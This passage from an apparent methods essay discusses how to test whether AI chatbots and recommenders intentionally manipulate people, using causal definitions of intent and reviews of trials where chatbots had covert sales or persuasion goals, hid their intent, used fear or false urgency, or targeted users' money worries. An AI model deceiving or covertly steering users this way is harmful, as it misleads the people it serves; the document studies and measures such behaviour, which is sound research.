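This result depends on the graph having no path from mood to the score. If people in a bad mood were more likely to keep watching, a path would run from the video through mood to the score, and the mood could count as intended. A researcher who leaves out that path is therefore assuming that the mood was not intended.

### A variable for the route

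The same calculation gives an awkward result for a recommender that shows each user what they like. This recommender also scores 1, since everyone watches. Always showing comedy scores 0.5, and guaranteeing that drama fans watch raises this to 1. So the helpful recommender also intends the user to watch, as any good recommender would. The test detects an intent to influence, which is compatible with honest service.

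What separates the two is how they get people to watch. The model has to contain that difference before any calculation can find it. One way is to put two new variables between the video and watching:

- Interest is "yes" if the video matches the user's taste.
- Craving is "yes" if the video is addictive.
- Watching is "yes" if either of them is.

For simplicity, this example assumes that addictive videos match nobody's taste. The alternative to each recommender is always showing comedy. Guaranteeing craving among drama fans would make them watch the comedy, raising the alternative's score to 1, so the addictive recommender intended the craving. It did not intend interest, because its videos never produced any. The helpful recommender intended interest but not craving. Both intended the user to watch, but only the addictive one intended to achieve this through craving.

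In a study of savings chatbots, the corresponding variable might be whether the customer believes the false deadline. Which variable to add depends on the definition of manipulation. A study that follows Klenk would need a variable for whether the message shows the customer any reason to choose the fund, and a study that requires covertness would need one for what the customer knows about the chatbot's aims.

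The choice of variables can change whether an outcome counts as intended, even when the facts stay the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it into a man on a side track, whose body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intended the hit but not the death. If one variable stands for both, that person intended the death. Likewise, a manipulation study that used a single variable for "believes the deadline and moves the money" could not distinguish an intention to cause the belief from an intention to cause the transfer.

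They also warn about causal chains in which the agent values both a step and its result. Suppose a student values good grades at 10, the job they will bring at 10, and studying at −1. If she were sure of good grades, she would get the job too and would stop studying. If she were sure only of the job, she would still study for the grades. The minimal set therefore contains only the grades, and the job is classed as unintended, although it was one of her reasons for studying. Adding a separate variable for the satisfaction she gets from good grades solves the problem. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so a model of a chatbot rewarded for both a customer's enthusiasm and the resulting sale would need a similar extra variable.

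There is no settled way to separate, say, a person's beliefs from their preferences. Carroll and colleagues count this ambiguity as a weakness of causal diagrams in general. Researchers can deal with this by fixing the variables before running the study and reporting whether another reasonable choice of variables would change the conclusion.

### Which alternatives to compare

Verdicts also depend on the alternatives. The table compares the recommender that shows only addictive videos, which scores 1, with one alternative at a time.

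| Alternative policy | Its expected score | What must be guaranteed to raise it to 1 | Whom did the recommender intend to make watch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | 0 | Everyone watches | Everyone |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | Drama fans watch | Drama fans |
| Always show drama | 0.5 | Comedy fans watch | Comedy fans |
| Match the user's taste | 1 | Nothing | Nobody |

The last row shows only that the score gives the recommender no reason to prefer addictive videos to suitable ones. The recommender could still show addictive videos, for instance because training happened to find that policy first.

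Adding alternative policies to the list affects the two definitions differently. Ward and colleagues require the inequality and the minimality condition to hold for only one alternative, so a longer list can add intentions but cannot remove any. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner check minimality against the whole list at once. If the list includes matching the user's taste, which scores 1 even when no outcome is guaranteed, the recommender intends nothing under their definition.

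Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner were aware that long lists of alternatives cause trouble. In their example, Daniel is choosing a charity programme and gets one point for every school or clinic it supports, minus one point for overheads. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics and scores 8. Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics and scores 6. Doing nothing scores 0. Daniel picks programme 1, presumably to support both schools and clinics. But if the 5 schools were guaranteed, programme 2 would score 9 and he would switch to it. Schools alone therefore form a minimal set, and Daniel seems not to have intended to support the clinics. Comparing programme 1 only with doing nothing gives the expected answer that he intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing the choice with a natural default, such as doing nothing, and with whatever society regards as the moral choice.

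In a study of manipulation, the most informative comparison is with the moral choice, which is the honest policy. This comparison tests why the system manipulated when it could have been honest, but it can reveal an intention only if the honest policy scores lower than the manipulative one.

Suppose the recommender has to guess the user's taste and is right 80% of the time. Matching videos to the guess now scores 0.8, while addictive videos still score 1. If craving were guaranteed in the 20% of cases where the guess is wrong, the honest policy would also score 1. So even when the honest policy is the alternative, the recommender intended the craving as a way to win over the users it would otherwise have lost.

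The incentive changes in the same way. When the recommender knew everyone's taste, one optimal policy made no use of craving, so there was no instrumental control incentive on craving, even though a recommender could still intend to use it. Once the recommender has to guess, every optimal policy relies on craving, and the incentive appears. Because a system can intend to use a route for which it has no incentive in this strict sense, finding no incentive on craving doesn't show that a particular recommender doesn't exploit it.

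### Inferring intention from behaviour

These calculations assume that the score in the causal model is the system's actual goal. If a researcher enters the bank's sales bonus as the enthusiastic savings chatbot's score, the inequality will imply that the chatbot intends to sell the fund, even though it keeps pitching when the sale is already secure. With a trained model, the researcher usually knows the reward used in training but not what the model learned to pursue.

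Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition that doesn't use a score. It treats the system as able to change its policy in response to changes in its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome makes the system change its policy. This definition keeps the minimality conditions on outcomes and settings.

They illustrate it with experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One program trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level. Although it had been rewarded for getting coins, that was not its reason for running. Another program trained on levels with coins in varied places and changed course to collect them, so it did intend to get the coin.

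The negative result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own, because checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin is infeasible, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. The same limit applies to testing a chatbot. If it acts for two reasons, like the man with the bomb, guaranteeing one of the outcomes it acts for will not stop it.

The behavioural definition gives the same verdicts as the expected-utility definition under two assumptions, as Ward and colleagues prove:

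1. The system is *robustly optimal*, which means that it gets the highest possible expected score after any intervention on its environment.
2. The system follows π instead of the alternative π′ only if π scores strictly higher.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that fixing an outcome makes the system switch from π to π′, but that the system did not intend the outcome. Then the inequality fails, so π's original score is higher than the score of π′ with the outcome fixed. Fixing an outcome at the value it already has under π doesn't change π's score. So π still scores higher than π′ after the intervention, and a robustly optimal system would not have switched.

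Conversely, suppose the system intended the outcome. Then π′ with the outcome fixed scores at least as much as π. If it scores more, a robustly optimal system switches. If the scores are equal, either policy is optimal, and only the second assumption guarantees a switch.

Equal scores occurred in the recommender calculation, where guaranteeing that the user watches gave every policy a score of 1. A recommender that had been showing addictive videos purely to gain viewers could then keep showing them without lowering its score, and the behavioural test would fail to detect its intention. The theorem also assumes that the researchers' model of the situation matches the system's. Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on the language model GPT-4, but they leave open how far such models meet the assumptions.

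A researcher can break the tie by adding a small penalty for influence. Suppose again that the recommender guesses the user's taste correctly 80% of the time, but each addictive video now loses 0.05 points. Addictive videos score 0.95 and matching videos 0.8, so the recommender still does best with addictive ones. If the user is certain to watch either way, matching videos score 1 and addictive ones 0.95, so a recommender that was showing addictive videos to get views should switch. Experiments on real chatbots need a similar penalty, such as a small deduction for longer messages, because a chatbot with nothing left to gain from persuasion may also have no reason to stop.

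## Measuring the effect on people

The recommender examples assumed that an addictive video makes people watch. With a real chatbot, a researcher has to measure whether, and how much, its messages change people. A randomised trial can do that, but the size of the effect depends on what the control arm does instead of talking to the chatbot.

### Three topics, three countries

Besides the investment task, Akbulut and colleagues ran two other tasks in each of their three countries. In one, participants gave a view on a policy the team picked at random, such as letting American police use live facial recognition in public places. In the other, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model.

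A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the 0 to 100 scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. It counted as reversed if it crossed the midpoint. The team assigned about a third of participants to the cards and a third to each of the two chatbots. The table gives the share of participants whose belief moved in the direction the cards or chatbot supported, calculated from the team's counts.

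| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot with a goal and cue instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, belief reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, belief reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, belief reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both chatbots influenced more people than the cards did. On health, the chatbot without cue instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards and did not reverse more. The chatbot with cue instructions did better than the cards only at reversing beliefs.

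The team also asked people to act, and here the effects were smaller. About 40% of chatbot users signed a petition on the policy, compared with 34% of those who had read cards. In the finance task, about 61% of chatbot users staked a small bonus on their investment plan, compared with 52% of card readers. Participants staked the bonus on whichever plan they had settled on, so a chatbot that only made people more confident would also raise this figure. Four other actions, such as donating to a campaign group or paying for a trial of the supplement, showed no reliable difference.

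Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results from one country therefore do not reliably predict results in another.

### Efficacy against propensity

To measure propensity, the team had a second language model read the chatbots' replies in the policy task and mark any of the eight manipulative cues. It found cues in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with cue instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. The two chatbots did not differ reliably on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three topics, they differed on three of twelve outcomes, and the chatbot with cue instructions had the larger effect each time. Those three differences were in finance or health, where the team did not count cues, so extra cues may or may not explain them.

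Failing to find a clear difference between two chatbots doesn't establish that they have the same effect. On policy, the chatbot given the cue instructions reversed 49% of beliefs and the other reversed 46%, with a little over 500 people in each group. These results are compatible with the cue instructions having any effect from a small loss to a gain of about nine percentage points.

Participants were less likely to adopt the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it vilified a group of people or cast doubt on the participant's news and other sources of information. These are correlations within conversations, and the team did not correct for the number it tested. The causation may also run the other way. If a chatbot appeals to fear when someone resists, those conversations will end in less agreement even if the appeals are persuasive.

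Cue counts also contain errors. The judging model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set, made up mostly of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters 57% of the time. Comparing the two arms is more reliable than using either arm's percentage alone, provided the judge makes similar mistakes in both.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) found a similar gap between tactics and effects. Its 1,035 participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and the researchers applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness rather than a count of tactics, was correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The correlation was weak, at 0.14. Researchers who want to know how much people's beliefs changed therefore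 have to ask them.

Akbulut and colleagues' definition requires manipulation to be deliberate, and neither measure shows whether it was. When the chatbot with cue instructions used fear, it was at least following those instructions. The other chatbot's 8.8% might have come from pursuing its goal or from a tendency to write persuasively.

### What the cards leave in

Because the card arm contained no AI, the difference in results between a chatbot arm and the card arm combines the effect of having a conversation with the effect of the chatbot's goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking may have helped people engage more deeply with the technical details of the funds than the cards did. If so, a chatbot with no goal might also have influenced many of them.

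The cards also differed between topics, which had a large effect on the results. The chatbot with cue instructions strengthened more beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but its odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.0 in health and 4.8 in finance, because the cards strengthened 58% of beliefs in health and only 17% in finance. The health cards carried reviews from a supposed focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

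The bank could separate the two effects by adding one arm. Suppose, as before, that ratings of the fund rise by 11 points among customers who talk with the savings chatbot and by 3 among those who talk with nobody. Suppose that they rise by 7 among customers who talk with the same chatbot when it has no goal. Then

11 − 3 = (11 − 7) + (7 − 3)

and of the 8 points the bank first measured, 4 come from the goal and 4 from the conversation. If the chatbot without a goal had also raised ratings by 11, the goal would have added nothing.

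Akbulut and colleagues tested a chatbot without a persuasive goal, but only with language models playing the participants. Instructed to help the user reach a decision, the chatbot used manipulative cues in 1.9% of its replies. The rate was 22.3% when it had a covert goal but no instructions to use the cues, and 64.5% when it had both the goal and the instructions. A goal alone therefore seems to raise the rate more than tenfold, at least with simulated users. A study with human participants would be needed to show whether a goal alone also changes people's minds more than an ordinary conversation does.

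### A chatbot told to be neutral

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had the control group talk to an AI too. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations. Some participants had to buy something, such as a fitness tracker, and others had to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For a buyer with $150 to spend on a tracker, the good option was an established model at $140, and one of the harmful ones was a $130 pre-order with no reviews. Participants rated all four options, chatted for at least ten turns with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4o, and then rated the options again.

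The study used three assistants. The neutral one had instructions to help the user find the most suitable option. The manipulative one had instructions to steer the user away from the good option and towards a particular harmful one, which would earn it 100 points. The third had the same goal and points, plus a list of psychological strategies such as flattery and false urgency. The figures are shares of decisions.

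| Decisions that moved to | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| the good option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| the good option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures. The results section and the detailed tables both have the ones above.)

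The hidden goal added about 33 percentage points to the rate of harmful moves in purchases and about 30 in emotional problems. The strategies added nothing to either. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' policy results, where a covert goal had about the same effect alone as with cue instructions.

The neutral arm shows why a control matters. More than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option even when the assistant was trying to help. The authors partly attribute this to biases that GPT-4o may have without any hidden goal. Their definition of a harmful move also includes switches between harmful options, which people may make just because they are unsure.

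But the neutral assistant also had a goal, which was to find the user the best option, and it moved nearly a third of purchase decisions to the good option. The 33 points therefore measure the difference between the effects of a helpful assistant and a harmful one. They don't show how far the harmful one moved people from what they would have chosen alone, because every arm included an AI. The prompts also differed in several ways, since the manipulative assistants had a target, a scale of points and an instruction to appear neutral. Any of these could have contributed to the difference.

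### Building the arm with no goal

A shopping experiment comes closer to isolating the goal. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so readers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time without any steering. Readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top picked one 22.4% of the time. Those who talked with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally picked one 26.8% of the time. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored books, readers picked one 61.2% of the time.

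Moving from search to chat added 4.4 points, which could be chance, and the instruction to persuade added 34.4, so nearly all of the effect in this study came from the instruction. The random choice of sponsored books also matters, because if the researchers had sponsored only good novels, a chatbot that honestly recommended good books would have seemed to be promoting the sponsored ones. Even so, the middle arm was not wholly neutral, because it put the sponsored books first.

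A chatbot can prefer one option even when it has been given no goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models on 540 everyday choices with two options each. Before setting any goal, they asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend. They kept a combination of model and choice only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of those agreed. About 96% of the combinations passed, so the models nearly always favoured one option. The researchers then told each model to get the customer to take the other option.

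The nine models with publicly available weights pushed that other option in 13.9% of replies without a goal and in 54.1% with one. No human customers took part, so these figures measure only the models' propensity to push it. A human trial would also benefit from first checking what the model recommends without a goal. If the bank's chatbot already recommends the fund, giving it the goal of selling the fund may change very little, and the trial will seem to show that goals don't matter.

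Measuring propensity requires a no-goal arm as much as measuring efficacy does. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a goal leads models to exploit customers who mention a weakness, such as being short of money. A kind model will mention a customer's money worries even without a goal, so a raw count of such mentions would mislead. They therefore paired each message mentioning a weakness with one stating the opposite, and compared how much the goal raised the rate of exploitation in each. Suppose a goal raises the rate from 5% to 30% among customers who say money is tight, and from 4% to 18% among those who say it isn't. The targeting effect is the difference between the 25-point and 14-point rises, or 11 points. The actual effect for money worries in the nine models was 10.4 points.

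For a test of intent, the bank would want these arms:

| Arm | What it adds to the arm above |
|---|---|
| Customers rate the fund twice, with nothing in between | (starting point: second thoughts and random drift) |
| Customers read a text with the facts about the fund | Information |
| Customers talk with a chatbot that has the same facts and no goal | Conversation, and the model's own leanings |
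| Customers talk with the same chatbot, with one added sentence giving it the goal | The goal |

The last two arms matter most. Their prompts should be identical apart from the added sentence, and their conversations should have the same minimum length. A bank that can afford only three arms could drop the text arm. One with more money could add a chatbot with the opposite goal, to see whether the influence reverses.

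The right comparison depends on the question. Suppose ratings of the fund rise by 11 points among customers who talk to the chatbot with a sales goal and by 3 among customers who talk to nobody, but fall by 1 among customers who talk to the chatbot without a goal, because it explains the fees so well. A test of intent needs the 12-point difference between the two chatbots. A regulator who asks how the sales chatbot affected customers would want the 8-point difference between talking to it and talking to nobody.

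Even a difference between the last two arms would not prove intent, because the enthusiastic chatbot might start its pitch whenever its prompt contains the word "sell" and continue regardless of who is listening.

### What later trials used as a control

Several human trials from the second half of 2026 have control groups that can't isolate the effect of the chatbot's goal. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), only some participants saw a warning, but all of them then talked with a model that was trying to change their views. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) compares two groups that talked with the same manipulative chatbot, one of which also saw labels pointing out its tactics. Both designs can show whether a protection works, but neither includes a group that talked with a chatbot without such a goal.

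Two other studies examine the influence itself. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), with 120 participants, found that manipulative framing changed people's behaviour and that appeals to authority worked best. An experiment on investment choices, described by the University of Bayreuth (2026), found that biased AI advice can steer people away from the best option even when they would otherwise have chosen it. Both studies measured the effect of slanted output, whatever the reason for the slant.

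Shen and colleagues included arms with and without a hidden objective, but the chatbots with a hidden objective also had prompts to use manipulative tactics, so the comparison changes two things at once. Their main outcome, the size of the belief shift in either direction, also hides the effect of a goal, because a customer who moves 10 points towards the fund counts the same as one who moves 10 points away.

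### Checks before trusting the result

Some models do not pursue the goal they are given. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the 15 models Jiang and colleagues tested, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under every kind of instruction. A trial with that model would probably find no effect on people, but that would not show that people resist persuasion. Shen and colleagues had people read a sample of conversations to check that the chatbot had pursued its assigned objective. This check takes little time and catches the problem.

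Researchers should also compare how many people finish in each arm. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance task, 1,020 people remained in the card arm, compared with 1,144 and 1,145 in the chatbot arms. If the team assigned people evenly, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred trials. The gap may have a harmless cause, such as uneven assignment. But if bored card readers were more likely to leave, those who stayed may have been unusually interested in investing, and the arms would differ in more than their treatment.

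Several decisions by one person are not independent evidence, and treating them as if they came from different people makes a result look more certain than it is. Sabour and colleagues' percentages come from 699 decisions by 233 people, and somebody who trusts the assistant about a fitness tracker will probably trust it about clothes. The team also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people, and the effect of the hidden goal remained large in both kinds of situation.

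## Measuring covertness and harm

A trial can show that a chatbot raised customers' ratings of a fund by 8 points without showing whether they knew what it was trying to do or whether they were worse off as a result. Asking customers is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because it concerns what they don't know. Measuring harm requires comparing how they fared with how they would have fared otherwise, which can't be observed directly.

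### Three things a person may not know

Franklin and colleagues recommend that the AI Act define subliminal techniques broadly, to cover cases where people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how the influence works, or of its effect on their decisions. With a chatbot, being aware of the attempt mostly means knowing the chatbot's goal.

Suppose a customer knows that the savings chatbot is there to sell her the fund. She doesn't know that the closing date is invented. She thinks she chose the fund for its returns, but she would have waited if there had been no deadline. She is aware of the goal, but unaware of the tactic and its effect on her. Asking whether she "felt manipulated" would combine her awareness of all three into one answer.

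### Asking people what happened

After readers had chosen their e-books, Salvi and colleagues asked whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, most readers missed the promotion, but those who noticed it could usually say what it favoured. Of the readers in this condition, 22.3% noticed something, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The detection score, which counted everyone who noticed nothing as zero, was 17.9%.

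Another group's chatbot also had instructions to hide its intent. Only 14.6% of those readers noticed anything, and the detection score fell to 9.5%. The share who picked a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%, probably because the chatbot toned down its sales talk. It wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, compared with 67 more without the instructions to hide its intent.

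Direct questions can influence the answers people give. Carroll and colleagues warn that people tend to agree when asked whether a system changed them. People can also misremember what they saw. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran a political persuasion experiment with 1,500 British adults, and 29.5% of those who had seen no "AI-generated" label remembered seeing one.

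A study can reduce the problem by starting with an open question. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* asked participants to say in their own words what the assistant had been trying to achieve, before revealing its hidden objective. The answers still include lucky guesses, so the bank should put the same question to customers whose chatbot had no goal. Suppose 30% of customers in the goal arm say that the chatbot wanted to sell them the fund, and 12% say so in the no-goal arm. If those who hadn't worked out the goal guess at the same rate in both arms, the share *k* who had really worked it out satisfies

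0.30 = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.12

which gives *k* ≈ 0.20. About 80% of customers were then unaware of the goal.

Awareness of tactics is harder to score, because the researcher needs to know which tactics the chatbot used. When two of the DISARM researchers separately labelled the tactics in 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The team then took the labels from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. A participant who fails to name a tactic may therefore disagree with the label rather than be unaware of the tactic.

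*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) ranks commercial influence by how hard it is to observe. Naming a product is the easiest to observe, followed by framing, redirecting what users do, and shaping their preferences over time. People can spot a product name, but to detect a slanted account they need to compare it with the one the model would otherwise have given. In the e-book study, the two habits most closely associated with a sponsored sale were adding caveats about the other books and describing those books flatly. These are correlations, but they suggest that readers who looked only for praise of the sponsored book would have missed much of what influenced them.

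Researchers can also test whether people are aware of the effect. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four Amazon products. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after an AI summary of the customer reviews, and again after some of the reviews themselves. Half saw the reviews before the summary. The change in rating after each source measured its influence. At the end, participants ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. In about two-thirds of cases, they ranked the more influential source higher. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had influenced them more, and in about 5% the reverse happened. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a person can be swayed by a summary and still find the reviews more helpful. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely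 on customers' own accounts of why they chose the fund.

Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how poorly people understand a system as a proxy for covertness. The bank could show customers the start of a new conversation and ask them to predict the chatbot's next reply. But few people understand even honest chatbots, so this test would also need a no-goal arm.

### Telling people the goal

An experiment can test for covertness without self-reports by telling one group of participants the AI's goal. If the AI influences that group less, its influence probably depended partly on people not knowing the goal.

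Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to change their minds with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was doing so. A third of them saw no disclosure, and a third saw a label telling them they were talking to an AI. The rest saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. The server running the chatbot never received the participant's group assignment, so the chatbot could not adjust to it. Opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

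The table compares this with three other studies. For the e-books, it uses the share of sponsored choices above the 20% expected from random picking.

| Study | What some participants learned | Reduction in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That they were talking to an AI | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 50% |
| *A light-touch AI literacy intervention* | That chatbots can be prompted to persuade; some also learned the direction | 48% |
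| *DISARM* | Tactics and hidden incentives, labelled during the conversation | 78% |
| Salvi and colleagues | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | 14%, which could be chance |

A disclosure tests covertness only if it tells participants something they didn't already know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, including 98 to 99% of those who saw no label.

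It is also unclear which part of a disclosure matters, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together. In one of the light-touch study's two experiments, a general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points, and a warning that also named the direction reduced it by 3.5. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two warnings work equally well, but general suspicion might account for most of the reduction.

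The bank can check this by giving half the customers in each arm, goal and no-goal, a warning that is true of any chatbot, such as that it may have instructions to persuade. Suppose the ratings of the fund rise as follows.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with the goal | 11 | 7 |
| Chatbot with no goal | 7 | 5 |

The warning lowers the rise by 4 points in the goal arm and by 2 points in the arm without a goal, so the part of the rise due to the goal falls from 4 points to 2.

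A smaller effect after disclosure doesn't show that the original influence was illegitimate, since people who learn that someone is trying to persuade them may discount good arguments along with bad ones. They may also under-report a change of mind to avoid looking gullible. Under-reporting is less likely to explain Salvi and colleagues' results, because readers were choosing a book they expected to receive, and disclosure made little difference there. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers learned from the labels which books had sponsors but weren't helped to see the chatbot's descriptions as sales talk. They also ran the labelled and unlabelled arms two weeks apart, which weakens the comparison. In DISARM, the chatbot had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, so some of the 78% may reflect gentler replies to participants whom the labels had put on guard.

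### Influence in plain view

Guilt trips and other kinds of open pressure can work even on people who recognise them. If the savings chatbot told a hesitant customer how much time it had spent on her, she might see what it wanted and give in anyway, in which case every measure above would record low covertness.

The disclosure experiments can't settle such cases. Half of the opinion change in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study remained despite disclosure, and it could have come from sound arguments, open pressure or both. Researchers who think manipulation can be open should therefore report covertness separately, and judge whether the influence was manipulative by measuring whether the message bypassed the person's reasoning.

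### Harm compared with what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the usual comparison, between how a person fares and how she would have fared otherwise, into a formula. Let *U* be how well off the person is after the action, and *U\** how well off she would have been had the agent taken some default action instead. Then

harm = E[max(0, *U\** − *U*)]

where the average runs over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is the same with *U* and *U\** swapped. An action's average effect on well-being equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

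Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it. Treatment 2 also saves 40% of patients who would otherwise have died, so its average effect is a gain of 30 percentage points in survival, the same as treatment 1's.

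A randomised trial that finds 50% survival without a treatment and 80% with it cannot show whether the treatment saved 30% of patients and killed none, or saved 50% and killed 20%. Likewise, if 50% of customers choose a suitable product on their own and 80% do so after talking with a chatbot, the chatbot may have talked anywhere from none to 20% of them out of a good choice. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about how individuals respond.

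The formula also needs a default action. For example, a customer with $1,000 might buy the fund after talking to the savings chatbot and have $1,020 a year later.

| Baseline | What she would have had | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Her plan before the conversation, to buy shares a friend had recommended | $950 | Benefit of $70 |
| No conversation, in which case she would have gone off the shares and left the money in her current account | $1,000 | Benefit of $20 |
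| A conversation with an honest chatbot, which would have led her to a savings account with no fees | $1,040 | Harm of $20 |

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question, and show how it depends on what the agent owes the person. Alice doesn't harm Bob by not giving him a set of golf clubs, unless she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them. By the same reasoning, a bank that presents its chatbot as an adviser owes its customers honest advice, so the third row is the right one for judging the chatbot. A regulator asking whether customers would be better off without the chatbot would use the second row.

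A rival definition has the same problem in another form. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) requires, roughly, that the action caused a worse outcome than some alternative would have, and that the person ended up below a default level of well-being. Under this definition, the chatbot harmed the customer if the default is $1,030 but not if it is $1,000, no matter how much better off the honest chatbot would have left them.

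Measuring harm to preferences also requires a baseline. People's tastes change on their own, often for the better, so using their starting preferences as the baseline would count every change as harm. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes using "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, to approximate having no recommender. A system whose users' preferences change very differently then deserves investigation. The paper concedes that any list of safe changes will probably be incomplete, so the method will flag some harmless systems. A random recommender also influences people, at least by showing them things they would never have looked for.

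The formula is also hard to apply when a system changes a person's preferences, because it takes those preferences as given. If a chatbot turns a cautious saver into someone who enjoys risk, she may be worse off by her old standards but better off by her new ones. A study can ask participants to judge the result both before and after they learn what the system was doing.

### What studies can measure without hurting anyone

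Salvi and colleagues came close to doing this. Readers could keep their chosen book or take $1 instead, then chose again after being told which books had sponsors. At first, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between arms, so readers steered by the chatbot seemed to value their books as much as anyone else. After the explanation, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three arms with a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page, which was not statistically reliable. Some of the fall in the chatbot arms may be due to annoyance at the deception, since the fall was just as large among readers who had seen the labels all along.

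In other trials, researchers decided in advance what counted as harm. Sabour and colleagues divided options into good and harmful, which makes scoring easy but relies on the researchers' idea of a good choice. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues, which captures only harm to the decision-making process. Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden incentive and asked participants how morally wrong it was, which measures their disapproval. None of these trials used Richens and colleagues' formula to calculate harm.

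Ethical requirements keep the stakes low in these studies. Shen and colleagues used fictional everyday scenarios, told participants that they were talking to an AI, let them stop at any time and explained everything at the end. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and the worst likely outcome was a disappointing e-book priced at $10 or less. With these precautions, an ordinary trial cannot study the "significant harm" in the EU's AI Act. Slow harms are also hard to study, because a debriefing that undoes the influence removes the effect that a follow-up a year later would have measured.

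## Reversing the goal the model is given

The goal-reversal test checks whether the direction of a model's influence follows the goal it is given. Researchers take one model and one topic, write two prompts that differ only in the goal, and assign people to them at random. Comparing a model that has a goal with the same model without one does not test this. A chatbot with a sales goal may raise ratings of a fund more than the same chatbot without one, but perhaps any goal would have the same effect. An instruction to persuade might make the model more talkative and confident, and ten minutes of confident talk about investing might raise ratings of the fund even if the instruction was to argue against it.

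The bank would instruct one chatbot to sell the fund and the other to talk customers out of it. If ratings of the fund rise with the first chatbot and fall with the second, the direction of the influence depends on the goal. If they rise with both, the model favours the fund whatever its instructions.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

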